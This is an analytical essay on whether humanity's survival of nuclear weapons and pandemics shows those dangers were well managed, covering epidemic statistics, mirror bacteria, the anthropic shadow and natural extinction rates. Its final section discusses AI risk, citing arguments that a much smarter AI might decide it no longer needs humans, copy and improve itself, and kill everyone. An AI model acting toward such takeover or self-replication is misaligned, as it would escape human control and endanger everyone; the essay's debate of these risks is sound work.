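| Transmission continues as numbers fall | Yes, from black rats | Yes, from other frogs and water | Partly |
| No earlier exposure to the germ | Yes | In many species | For new diseases |

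Humans clearly don't meet the first condition. Many human diseases, including plague and influenza, have animal reservoirs, but to cause extinction a reservoir would have to keep infecting people everywhere they live. Even in Hawaii, where at least 12 species of land bird disappeared around the time that avian malaria arrived, several others survived on mountains too cold for the disease to spread.

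A germ that lives only in humans would have no other host species to sustain it as people died out. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a paper on Tasmanian devils, reported no known case of a germ confined to one host species driving that species completely extinct. The paper warned that a contagious cancer might do so to the devils, because they spread it by biting, especially when they mate, and would keep seeking mates as their numbers fell. The devils have since evolved rapidly in genes related to resistance.

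Humans would probably evolve too slowly to benefit in the same way during a fast pandemic, but most people who survive an infection gain some immunity. *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue* finds in simulations that extinction is least likely when hosts can recover with immunity. Unlike the rats, people can also deliberately avoid infection, leave an infected area and develop vaccines.

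Disease played a part in only 31 of the 833 known extinctions since 1500, or 3.7 percent. McCallum and colleagues think the true share is higher, because germs are hard to detect and leave little evidence once a species has gone. They also describe how a normally harmless bacterium killed up to 60 percent of all saiga, an antelope of central Asia, during unusually hot and humid weather. Disease can therefore kill much of a species, but killing the last survivors usually takes something more. For humans, that could be another disaster. If a nuclear war left only a few thousand people, they would meet the first condition in the table.

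### Can past epidemics predict an extinction?

Statisticians have tried to estimate the chance of extreme epidemics from the sizes of past ones. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb studied 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the start of Covid-19. The median death toll was 76,000, but a few enormous epidemics raised the average to 4.9 million. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that pandemics pose a "potentially existential risk for humanity".

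Cirillo and Taleb's data seem to follow a power law, in which the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−1/ξ). They estimated ξ at 1.62, so an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. A simple power law also allows epidemics that kill more people than exist. To avoid this, they stretched the scale so that a death toll equal to the world's population became infinitely large, fitted the curve and converted the results back.

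The paper's fitted curve implies odds of extinction, though the paper does not state them. The record contains about one epidemic per century that killed at least 200,000 people. On the curve, about 1 in 800 epidemics of that size or larger would kill 99 percent of humanity. About 1 in 1,600 would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, which would happen about once every 150,000 years.

These odds are not credible. They imply that half of the diseases that killed 99 percent of humanity would also kill 99.99 percent of the remaining 77 million people, including those in the most isolated places. Nothing in the data supports that implication, which results from how the method stretches the scale near its upper limit. The first estimate is also very uncertain. Changing ξ by one standard error in either direction moves it from 1 in 800 to about 1 in 180 or 1 in 13,000.

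Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve fits them equally well. Under this curve, the probability of extreme death tolls eventually falls much faster. But it also becomes unrealistic if extended far enough. With Corral's fitted values, about 1 in 3,000 epidemics would kill more than 8 billion people.

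Marani's group used a larger and more recent set of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with death tolls for 182. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics end. They measured each epidemic's intensity, the share of the world's population it killed per year, and found that epidemics ten times as intense are about five times as rare. At the recent rate of new outbreaks, they expect a pandemic as intense as the 1918 flu about once in 400 years.

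In a conference abstract the same year, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of the world's people would occur at least once every 12,000 years on average. They assumed that a vaccine or treatment would take a year to arrive. A World Economic Forum article (2021) presented the result as a threat to human life that was statistically likely within 12,000 years. But "most" could mean little more than half, which would leave billions alive.

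The 1918 pandemic killed 5.7 people per thousand per year, so killing everyone within a year would take an intensity 175 times as high. By the same power-law curve, an epidemic that intense would be about 39 times as rare as another 1918, or once in 16,000 years. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so that rate is hard to believe. The calculation also goes far beyond the evidence, because 1918 is the most intense epidemic in the data.

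A blog post, *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, fits power laws to different groups of the worst years in Marani's epidemic data from 1500 onwards, corrected for missing deaths. Depending on which years are included, the estimated chance of extinction per year ranges from 0.08 percent to less than 1 in 10^33. The lowest estimate is based on only two years, 1519 and 1520, when epidemics struck the Americas. One reader who had analysed the same data found that a power law with a cutoff fits well and gives extreme pandemics a much lower probability. The post also offers a personal guess that the risk from natural pandemics is below 1 in 10 billion a year.

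The worst years in these data also reflect the long isolation of the Americas, and no large population is that isolated today. Statistics of past epidemics are good evidence that the next one could be much worse than Covid-19, but we can't tell from them whether a disease would reach the last few thousand people. The evidence about isolation, resistance and reservoirs is more useful for that, and it indicates that a single natural disease is very unlikely to cause human extinction.

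### Diseases that people design

Much of that evidence would not apply to a germ that people designed. Natural selection favours germs that spread rather than germs that kill, and can only change existing germs in small steps. A designer would not have the same limits. A natural pandemic also usually starts in one place, which gives distant countries some time to respond, but an attacker might not give them that time.

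Experts disagree widely about how much this raises the risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered extinction from an engineered agent extremely unlikely but not impossible, and Toby Ord, whose estimate for the coming century was as high as 1 in 30, though his figure covers existential catastrophe and not only extinction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.01 percent chance of causing extinction by 2100, while subject experts gave them 1 percent.

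Mirror bacteria, which leading biologists warned against in 2024, are the clearest example of an organism outside the usual limits. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. In natural life, the amino acids are almost all left-handed and the sugars are right-handed (WHO, *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). A mirror bacterium would have the opposite forms of all these molecules.

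The warning came from 38 researchers in 10 countries, some of whom had worked towards mirror life themselves. Because immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, they might miss mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, signatories argue that work towards mirror life should stop unless compelling new evidence shows that the risks are acceptable.

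If the warning is right, mirror bacteria could meet the conditions that natural human diseases mostly fail to meet. They could live in soil and water, so they could keep spreading without people and survive after killing their hosts. Wind, water or animals could carry them across closed borders. They might also infect crops and livestock. In their longer technical report, which Hanks quotes in the online magazine The Debrief, the researchers warn that mirror bacteria could drive vulnerable plants and animals extinct. They add that releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria would have little realistic chance of preventing large and irreversible harm.

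But nobody has shown that mirror bacteria would thrive outside a laboratory. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for them. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that they might still spread on the scarcer nutrients they could use, because so little would attack them.

The US National Academies held a workshop on these questions in September 2025. Its proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), report individual opinions, not a consensus. Participants disagreed widely about whether mirror bacteria could survive in nature, whether anything would eat them and how well the immune system would respond. Participants also stressed that mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting medicines, carry few of these risks because they cannot reproduce. Several wanted clear technical milestones at which research would stop while experts reviewed the danger.

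Mirror bacteria remain hypothetical. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some scientists think they are more than ten years away, and The Biologist reports that the scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is now trying to make them. But Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds that preventing their creation is proving harder than one might expect. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a RAND report by Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), recommends starting now on laws and treaties, which take years to agree, and treating countermeasures only as a limited fallback.

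Researchers may be able to settle some of the disagreement without building a mirror organism. Participants at the National Academies workshop suggested testing how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which, unlike living bacteria, cannot multiply or escape into the wild.

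## Is having survived evidence that the danger was managed?

Human survival is very weak evidence that people managed nuclear weapons or disease well, because managing either one badly probably would not have killed everyone. The absence of a nuclear war is better evidence that people managed the weapons well, though it is still modest. People can easily confuse survival with the absence of war because both are true today.

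### The argument from survival

People who find the record reassuring reason roughly like this:

1. For decades, humanity has lived with a hazard that could have killed everyone.
2. If people had managed it badly, everyone would probably be dead by now.
3. People are still alive.
4. Therefore, people probably managed it well.

The weak step is the claim that bad management would probably have killed everyone. For nuclear weapons, this requires that bad management would probably have led to a war and that the war would probably have left no survivors. The evidence on food and refuges makes the second condition very doubtful.

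A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A ratio of 1 means the observation favors neither.

Suppose a careful world has a 1 percent chance of nuclear war over the whole period and a careless world has a 50 percent chance. If any nuclear war would kill everyone, people survive in 99 percent of careful worlds and 50 percent of careless ones. Survival is therefore about twice as likely in a careful world, so someone who initially thought the two kinds of world equally likely should become about 66 percent confident that the world was careful.

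If a war would instead kill everyone only 1 time in 100, the chance of extinction is 0.01 percent in the careful world and 0.5 percent in the careless one. Survival is then 0.9999/0.995, or about 1.005, times as likely in the careful world, so the same person's confidence should rise from 50 percent to 50.1 percent.

The absence of nuclear war still favours the view that governments were careful by about 2 to 1, because that ratio doesn't depend on how many people a war would have killed. An argument that governments handled nuclear weapons well should therefore rest on the absence of war, not on human survival.

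A ratio of 2 to 1 is not very strong evidence, and it depends on how dangerous a careless world would be. The ratio would be almost 10 to 1 if carelessness meant a 90 percent chance of war, but only 1.1 to 1 if it meant a 10 percent chance. The calculation also cannot show that care made war unlikely, because any other reason for a low chance of war would fit the record equally well.

The record also contains close calls. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) lists causes that include computer faults, power failures, bad intelligence, navigation errors and a bomber crash. Suppose that, among worlds that avoided war, a record with this many close calls is four times as likely in a careless world as in a careful one. Combined with the absence of war, it then favours carelessness by about 2 to 1 (4/1.98). The figure of four is a guess, and it could be too high, since careful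 governments might notice and record more of their mistakes. Even so, an estimate should count the close calls as well as the years without war.

For disease, the absence of a catastrophe can't be cited as evidence of good management, because the pandemics happened. Humanity survived the Black Death when nobody knew what caused it, so survival isn't evidence that people managed it well. Differences in death rates are much better evidence. The 1918 influenza devastated Western Samoa but never reached American Samoa, which shows that management can matter enormously, even though the species would have survived in either case.

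### The anthropic shadow

Some researchers think that survival is even less informative than these calculations suggest, because of an observation selection effect. Only surviving observers can study the past, so they will always find that their own ancestors lived through it, however dangerous it was.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) is the best-known account of the problem. In its example, an enormous volcanic eruption has an even chance of happening in every million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. If 1,000 planets were in that position, after a million years 500 would have had an eruption, and people would have survived on only 50 of those. People would also have survived on all 500 planets that had no eruption. Of the 550 planets with people still alive, only 50, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. If the survivors took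 1 in 11 as the true chance, their estimate would be 5.5 times too low.

The general formula for this underestimate is:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

Here P is the chance of the catastrophe in a given period, Q is the chance that humanity survives it, and η is the true chance of the catastrophe divided by the survivors' estimate.

| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | Underestimate (η) when P is 50% |
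|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 times |
| 50% | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 1.06 times |
| 99% | 1.005 times |

As Q approaches zero, the underestimate grows without limit. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we can't reliably infer from history how often events that would certainly kill everyone occur. The bias almost disappears when Q is close to one, because a hazard that leaves survivors 99 times in 100 rarely eliminates everyone who could report it.

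Ćirković and colleagues were mainly concerned with natural hazards such as asteroids, huge eruptions and nearby exploding stars. They note that evidence from beyond the Earth can reduce the bias. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, which would be visible whether or not a similar explosion had ever sterilised a planet like Earth.

### Is the correction a mistake?

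The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow should make no difference to anyone's estimate. Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the figure of 5.5, but objects that it only describes what survivors would probably find if the true chance were one in two. Real survivors already know what they have found and want to estimate the true chance. Their own survival is evidence that this chance is low, and the correction leaves that evidence out.

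Suppose a planet's people have lived through eleven periods, one of which had an eruption, and any eruption has a 10 percent chance of leaving survivors. They want to compare two possible values for the chance of an eruption in each period, 1 in 11 and 1 in 2.

| Evidence | Which value it favours |
|---|---|
| People survived all eleven periods | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| Given that they survived, there was just one eruption | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
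| Both together | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The chance of surviving all eleven periods is 39 percent if an eruption has a 1 in 11 chance in each period, but only 0.14 percent if it has a 1 in 2 chance. Once people know that they survived, a quiet record is less reassuring, because any survivors on a planet where eruptions are likely would probably have had a quiet history too. Ćirković and his co-authors describe this effect, which is real but much smaller than the evidence from survival itself. Together, they support an eruption chance close to the observed frequency.

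Thomas compares this with a study of diet. A researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 and finds that none of them has died of a heart attack has learned nothing about whether their diet is healthy. If the researcher had instead picked ten people at random in their youth, and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence that their diet was healthy. Everyone reaches 100 in both studies, but in the first this is only because the researcher chose people who already had.

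Thomas also imagines a Martian who watches the Earth from safety. The Martian would have existed even if an eruption had killed every human, so no selection effect applies and it can estimate the chance of an eruption from the observed frequency. A human with the same records knows everything relevant that the Martian knows. Thomas argues that they should reach the same estimate, since the fact that the human could not have seen a different history doesn't change what the actual history supports.

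This argument depends on a disputed question about how to reason about one's own place in the world. Someone who has forgotten who they are might think the world contains either 10 people or 100. Learning that they are one particular person favours the smaller world by 10 to 1, because each person makes up a larger share of it. Extinction also affects how many people ever live, so this kind of reasoning could change the odds people assign to past disasters. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on such puzzles, since nobody estimates a coin's bias by first asking how the result will affect the future population. Thomas admits that this is one of the more controversial parts of the case.

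Others had doubted the anthropic shadow before. The online entry *Anthropic shadow* lists a June 2022 forum post called "Against Anthropic Shadow". One source of confusion is that survivors of very dangerous worlds do underestimate the danger on average. But survivors don't know which kind of world they live in, and very dangerous worlds leave few survivors.

Thomas has the stronger argument, because a method that ignores part of the evidence needs a good reason to do so. For nuclear war, however, it hardly matters who is right. The last column of the table shows how strongly the absence of war favours the careful world over the careless one if we take survival for granted, as the correction for the shadow does.

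| Chance that a war kills everyone | Survival alone | No war | No war, taking survival for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.98 to 1 | 1.98 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.33 to 1 | 1.98 to 1 | 1.49 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.05 to 1 | 1.98 to 1 | 1.88 to 1 |
| 1% | 1.005 to 1 | 1.98 to 1 | 1.97 to 1 |

If every nuclear war killed everyone, no survivor would remember one, so someone who accepts the anthropic shadow would learn nothing from the absence of war about how well the danger was managed. If a nuclear war killed everyone only 1 time in 100, nearly half the survivors in worlds that managed the danger carelessly would remember a war. People today could then learn almost as much from the absence of war as a Martian, whose survival never depended on it. Anyone who says that nuclear war could never have ended the species therefore can't use human survival as evidence of good management, but can still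 use the absence of war with almost no correction.

### Hazards with no survivors

Survival is weaker evidence of safety when the danger is one that nobody could live through. Physicists have considered whether a particle collider could trigger vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space into a different state that would destroy the Earth and everything near it. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders were safe because cosmic rays had struck the Earth and the Moon at far higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without harm. Ćirković and his co-authors reject this reasoning because nobody would be here to discuss it if vacuum decay had happened nearby.

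Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem in 2005. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because those planets had the most time to produce observers before being destroyed. The Earth formed fairly late, and from this they calculated, at 95 percent confidence, that such events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas thinks they could simply have used the absence of any such event in the Earth's part of space in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang, which gives a minimum average gap of 4.5 billion years.

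Those answers differ by less than a factor of two, and under both, a disaster in any given century is extremely unlikely. So the choice of method matters less for this hazard than the philosophical dispute might suggest.

### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

The best inference from survival concerns natural hazards, which people have faced for as long as they have existed. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to limit the risk from all natural causes at once, including any that nobody has identified. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, the probability of surviving for t years is:

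P(survival) = e^(−μt)

If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of ending humanity each year, our species would have had only about a one in a million chance of surviving 200,000 years, so a rate that high is very hard to believe. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would have given humanity a 10 percent chance of surviving that long, so rates above that are unlikely but possible.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of surviving this long | Yearly risk that gives a one in a million chance |
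|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Similar fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The longer records give tighter limits, but they also rely more on the assumption that earlier humans faced the same risks as people today.

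Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the selection effect could distort their result. They assumed that early humans had to develop something further, such as language or science, before anyone could study the record. In their simplest model, this development happens by chance at a constant rate. However low that rate is, the limits on the yearly risk rise by less than a factor of two.

The bias stays small because people in a very dangerous world would seldom have a long history behind them. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years but typically needs a million years to develop science. The few species that succeeded would mostly be unusually quick ones, so their scientists would find a record of only about 1,000 years. Human scientists find a record hundreds of times as long.

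This reply fails if science always takes the same amount of time to develop. If no species could develop it in less than 200,000 years, then every scientist would look back on at least that many years of survival, even in a very dangerous world. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors find a fixed timetable implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas argues that even with a fixed timetable, the survival record would still be evidence of a low risk, because people had to survive that long to develop science.

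Evidence that doesn't depend on human survival also supports these limits. Even the highest common estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. Other human species lasted a median of about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. The fossil record also shows 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

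The same method shows that the nuclear record can prove little. By the same 10 percent standard, eighty years without extinction makes a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 35 unlikely (80/2.3), but a risk that high could be ruled out without the record. The same limit applies to the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war, since none has happened. If such a war would end the species 1 time in 100, the limit on extinction falls to about 1 in 3,500 a year. That extra reassurance comes from the physical evidence about fallout, soot and food rather than from the 80-year record.

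Snyder-Beattie's group compared the extinction risk from the Cuban missile crisis with the natural extinction risk, using Kennedy's estimate that the odds of war were at least one in three. If only 1 in 1,000 nuclear wars caused extinction, the risk in 1962 would have been at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious upper limit on the yearly natural risk, and more than 250 times their tightest limit. So a hazard that would almost certainly leave survivors can be more likely to cause human extinction than all natural hazards combined.

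### Does the old record still apply?

The limits on natural risk hold only if the risk has stayed the same or fallen. Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argues that very large pandemics may not meet this condition. The risk has changed over time and the historical record has selection biases, so the rarity of such pandemics in that record is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems.

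Seth Baum, who directs a research institute on global catastrophes, explains one of Manheim's points. For most of prehistory people lived in small, scattered groups, so a disease could have killed every member of an isolated group and died out with them, leaving no sign archaeologists could recognise. The same disease today might spread around the world. Baum (2022) concludes in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* that deep history is consistent even with a high risk of extinction from natural pandemics.

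That is correct for deep history. But regular contact between the Americas and the rest of the world began only in 1492, and by the 10 percent standard, surviving about 530 years in a connected world rules out only yearly risks above about 1 in 230. A yearly risk of 1 in 230 would mean a 35 percent chance of extinction per century.

But the death tolls of epidemics in those 530 years are evidence too. If diseases that could kill everyone were at all common, diseases that killed half of humanity should be even more common. Historians know of no epidemic since 1492 that killed even a tenth of the world's people. Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues argue that anyone who thinks natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the species each year must explain how modern life has made disease between 14 and 870 times as dangerous as their limits allow for all natural causes together.

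Travel could also make some epidemics less severe. Freethink's *Air travel could be stopping the next plague* describes a model from the University of Oxford in which milder outbreaks spread between populations and leave people better able to resist deadlier ones. This would presumably help only against germs related to those already circulating, so it would offer little protection against a wholly new disease.

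Baum objects more broadly that modern civilisation has weaknesses that earlier people did not have. Solar storms are the clearest example. For almost all of human history, they did people practically no harm. A storm in 1859 disrupted the telegraph, and a similar one now could damage power grids, satellites and pipelines. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once in 500 years. Early humans must have lived through many hundreds of them without noticing, but their survival is not evidence of what one would do to a modern city.

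Natural events could also cause disasters through human reactions. Baum found seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space hit the atmosphere or the ground and prompted some military response. A government could mistake the explosion of a small, otherwise harmless meteor for an attack and start a nuclear war. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins repeat Baum's caution in their review when they give the figure of 1 in 870,000.

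Baum's examples are much more convincing about the collapse of civilisation than about extinction. Complex societies have existed for only about 10,000 years, and the present global economy for a tiny part of that, so there is no long record of their survival. People, however, now have some large advantages over their ancestors, because there are billions of them, spread across every habitable continent and thousands of islands. The risk of extinction would be greater if everyone came to depend on the same fragile systems. Baum imagines a future in which civilisation collapses, only subsistence farmers can survive and none are left. The world is far from that point, since hundreds of millions of smallholders still farm today.

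### What smaller disasters can teach

Even if nuclear war and past pandemics were not extinction-level hazards, how people handled them might show how they would handle one that was. Some abilities do not depend much on how many people a disaster would kill. An organisation that can detect an outbreak early could detect a worse one with the same laboratories. A government that has learned to check a warning before acting on it could do the same with many kinds of warning.

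Tegmark gives an example of people acting on a danger that nobody had experienced. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both said that research on nuclear winter had helped lead to the deep cuts in nuclear weapons that began in the 1980s. Politicians' explanations of their own decisions are weak evidence of what caused them, but these suggest that a scientific warning can affect policy at the highest level.

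The same case also shows a serious failure of foresight. The superpowers had kept large arsenals for decades before scientists noticed the danger from smoke. Governments had also underestimated the effects of radiation, and by 2015 the United States had paid more than $2 billion to people exposed to it through uranium work and nuclear tests. If nuclear winter had been certain to kill everyone, people would have lived with an extinction-level hazard for all that time without knowing it. As long as no war happened, they would have survived that hazard whether or not they knew about it.

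Asteroids are a better example of foresight, and they are a real extinction-level hazard. Astronomers have found more than 90 percent of the large ones that pass near the Earth and know that none of those is on course to hit it. People learned about the danger from old craters and from impacts too small to threaten the species, before a large asteroid struck in human history. The evidence of good management is the list of orbits, which would be just as strong if a large asteroid had hit the Earth in the Middle Ages and some people had survived.

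Humanity cannot learn from a first disaster if that disaster kills everyone. Tegmark contrasts this with fire. People burned down many buildings before they invented the fire extinguisher, and they could recover from those mistakes because each fire left plenty of survivors to learn from it. With more powerful technologies, Tegmark argues, people should aim to get things right the first time, because they may not have another chance.

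A good safety record can be very misleading. Suppose a society introduces a dangerous technology with a 20 percent chance of disaster each year. After the first disaster it improves its rules, and the chance falls to 1 percent. A disaster within 20 years is almost certain (the chance of avoiding one is 0.8^20, or about 1 percent), and after that the society will probably have many quiet decades. Its historians could truthfully say that it had learned to manage the technology. If it handled an extinction-level technology the same way, it would have about a 99 percent chance of dying out within 20 years.

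To judge whether a society could handle an extinction-level hazard, it helps to ask when the society adopted its safeguards. Safeguards it adopted before any accident are much better evidence of this ability than those it adopted after one. A long period without accidents can be misleading if it began with a disaster that frightened people into being careful.

The possibility that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere was the clearest example of a danger that people had to assess correctly the first time. Castle Bravo's designers could learn from their mistake when the bomb released far more energy than they expected, but an equally large mistake about whether nitrogen in the air would ignite could have left nobody alive to correct it. Physicists therefore had to rely on calculation alone.

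The Manhattan Project physicists' calculations are good evidence that they took the danger of igniting the atmosphere seriously before the first test. The atmosphere's survival is not evidence of this, because a bomb could not ignite the air and the test would have been just as safe if nobody had thought about the problem. Survival was equally likely with careful or careless physicists, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

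## What does the record say about the risk from AI?

The history of nuclear weapons and pandemics is only weak evidence about whether AI could kill everyone. Those hazards were probably never extinction-level, so surviving them doesn't show that humanity can manage one that is. But the same finding also supports people who doubt the warnings about AI, because some educated people predicted human extinction from these earlier hazards and were wrong.

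### The argument from experience

In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, a July 2023 blog post, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates discussed several common fears about AI, including that a future system might decide it no longer needs humans and try to get rid of them. He replied that people have controlled the dangers of new inventions before. After the first car crashes, for example, governments introduced speed limits instead of banning cars. He also likened AI to nuclear weapons, according to Pringle's *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (2023).

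Speed limits, like the fire extinguisher, came after accidents that left plenty of people alive to learn from them. Learning from accidents also suits most of the AI risks that Bill Gates discusses. *What Bill Gates Thinks About the Risks From AI* (Henshall, 2023) lists five from his post: misinformation, cyberattacks, lost jobs, biased or invented answers, and harm to students' learning. Experience with earlier technologies is a reasonable guide to all five, but a much poorer guide to the risk of extinction from AI. Henshall adds that Gates also signed the 2023 statement on that risk.

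Klyman and Piliero (2024) make the nuclear comparison more directly in *AI and the A-bomb*, writing that the world invented "the ability to destroy all of humanity" and then managed to prevent the use and spread of the weapons. The evidence on fallout, soot and food doesn't support the first claim. The second is mostly true, since nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though nine countries now have them. So governments have avoided a global catastrophe, which is some reason to think rivals can hold back from using a dangerous technology.

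Klyman and Piliero themselves doubt that this success will carry over to AI. Dozens of companies develop AI, the same system can help design a medicine or a nerve agent, and nobody can take back a model once its developer has released it openly. They also note that governments created nuclear controls in response to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

The RAND researcher Nidhi Kalra appeals to a much longer record. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, Kalra calls humans "an incredibly resilient species, looking back over millions of years". Two of Kalra's colleagues thought AI did threaten humanity's future. Millions of years of survival are good evidence about the risk from volcanoes and asteroids, but early humans never had to compete with a more capable machine.

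### What the pessimists say about nuclear war

Some of the people most worried about AI agree that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone. In the book's online supplement, *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* lists ten reasons why such an AI would be harder to manage than nuclear weapons. One is that a nuclear war would probably leave people alive to rebuild. Others are that bombs don't make plans, copy themselves or improve themselves, and that world leaders already fear nuclear war and work to prevent it.

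Yudkowsky and Soares also say that engineers understand nuclear weapons well enough to calculate roughly how powerful one will be. This slightly overstates their understanding, since Castle Bravo released far more energy than its designers expected and scientists overlooked the danger from smoke for 37 years. But these mistakes support Yudkowsky and Soares's case, because if a fairly simple technology produced surprises that large, a more complicated one such as AI could produce worse ones.

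Toby Ord said in *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, that he had not rated nuclear war a greater existential risk partly because scientists know of no way a nuclear war with current arsenals could kill everyone. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human aims. Someone who accepts these figures can believe that humanity could always have survived a nuclear war and still think AI is 100 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

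Ord draws his lessons about management from Covid-19, which he says was not an existential risk. Countries cooperated for a few months and then divided along political lines, and health agencies he had admired performed worse than he expected. But scientists had several vaccines ready within a year, much faster than experts thought possible. This mixed performance is better evidence of how people might handle an AI emergency than humanity's survival is, because Covid-19 never threatened that survival.

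### Failed predictions of doom

A different argument for optimism is that people have often predicted disaster and been wrong. The Economic Times' *Why I am an Opt'AI'mist* (2025), by the columnist Swaminathan Aiyar, points to fears of nuclear winter and of running out of resources. It cites a bet in which the economist Julian Simon correctly predicted that metal prices would fall, while the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that they would rise. Aiyar expects human ingenuity to cope with AI too.

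Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, cites Bertrand Russell, who told Playboy in 1963 that the human race might well die out before the end of the century because of nuclear war. Russell put the odds at "about three to one against survival".

Survival alone doesn't show that Russell was wrong, because even if the chance of extinction had been 75 percent, humanity would have had a 1 in 4 chance of surviving. The stronger evidence against him concerns the physical effects of nuclear war. If a full-scale exchange had a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, then even if one such war had been certain, the chance of extinction would have been 5 percent, and Russell's figure was at least 15 times too high. This argument is weaker for anyone who thinks a nuclear war was more likely than that to end the species, because Russell might then have been right about the danger and humanity might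 have been lucky to survive.

But Russell was a philosopher, and the specialists were usually more careful. The physicists who studied whether a bomb could ignite the air concluded that it could not, and Sagan and his colleagues wrote only that nobody could exclude extinction. Some of the most prominent warnings about AI come from specialists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found deep learning. They know far more about the technology than Russell knew about fallout, but they have nothing like the calculations that eventually settled how far fallout could kill.

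*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor in Palladium, has the fullest history of such fears. Landau-Taylor traces them to the First World War, after which many people expected the next war to destroy civilisation. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin predicted that air power would wipe out European civilisation. The Second World War killed around 7 percent of Europeans, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War did in the 1600s.

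Landau-Taylor finds a common pattern in the later fears. Researchers identify something that could destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Some of them then vividly describe it happening within a decade or two, and activists and journalists repeat this without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years, most people lose interest. Landau-Taylor thinks that people who warn about AI make the same unjustified leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon", but accepts that each prediction should be judged on its merits.

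### How much do the failures prove?

Some of these predictions have not failed. Nuclear winter is a forecast of what would follow a nuclear war, and that war hasn't happened. But Landau-Taylor cites two real tests of the theory. Smoke from the oil wells that burned in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canada's 2017 wildfires cleared faster than the models expected. Both are fair evidence against the more severe forecasts, though the Canadian smoke also confirmed that sunlight can lift soot high into the stratosphere.

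Other predictions may have failed because people acted on them, so a count of failed predictions may include warnings that helped prevent a disaster. Landau-Taylor writes that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up its pollution during the 1970s, and that this largely solved the problem.

The examples also depend on who chooses them. algon33's *the doomers were right* mentions that the AI researcher Yann LeCun has compared fears of AI with old fears about coffee. In 2024 Scott Alexander replied on the blog Astral Codex Ten that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. Past false alarms can serve as a guide only if someone shows that they are more common than dangers people ignored, and Alexander doubts that anyone has. He admits that his own side makes a similar mistake when it cites Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear chain reactions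 impossible less than a day before Szilard worked out how one could happen.

Even a fair count of failures would leave a substantial risk. Suppose someone has no idea how often such fears come true and begins by treating every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n fears have failed and none has come true, a standard formula gives the next one this chance:

P = 1 / (n + 2)

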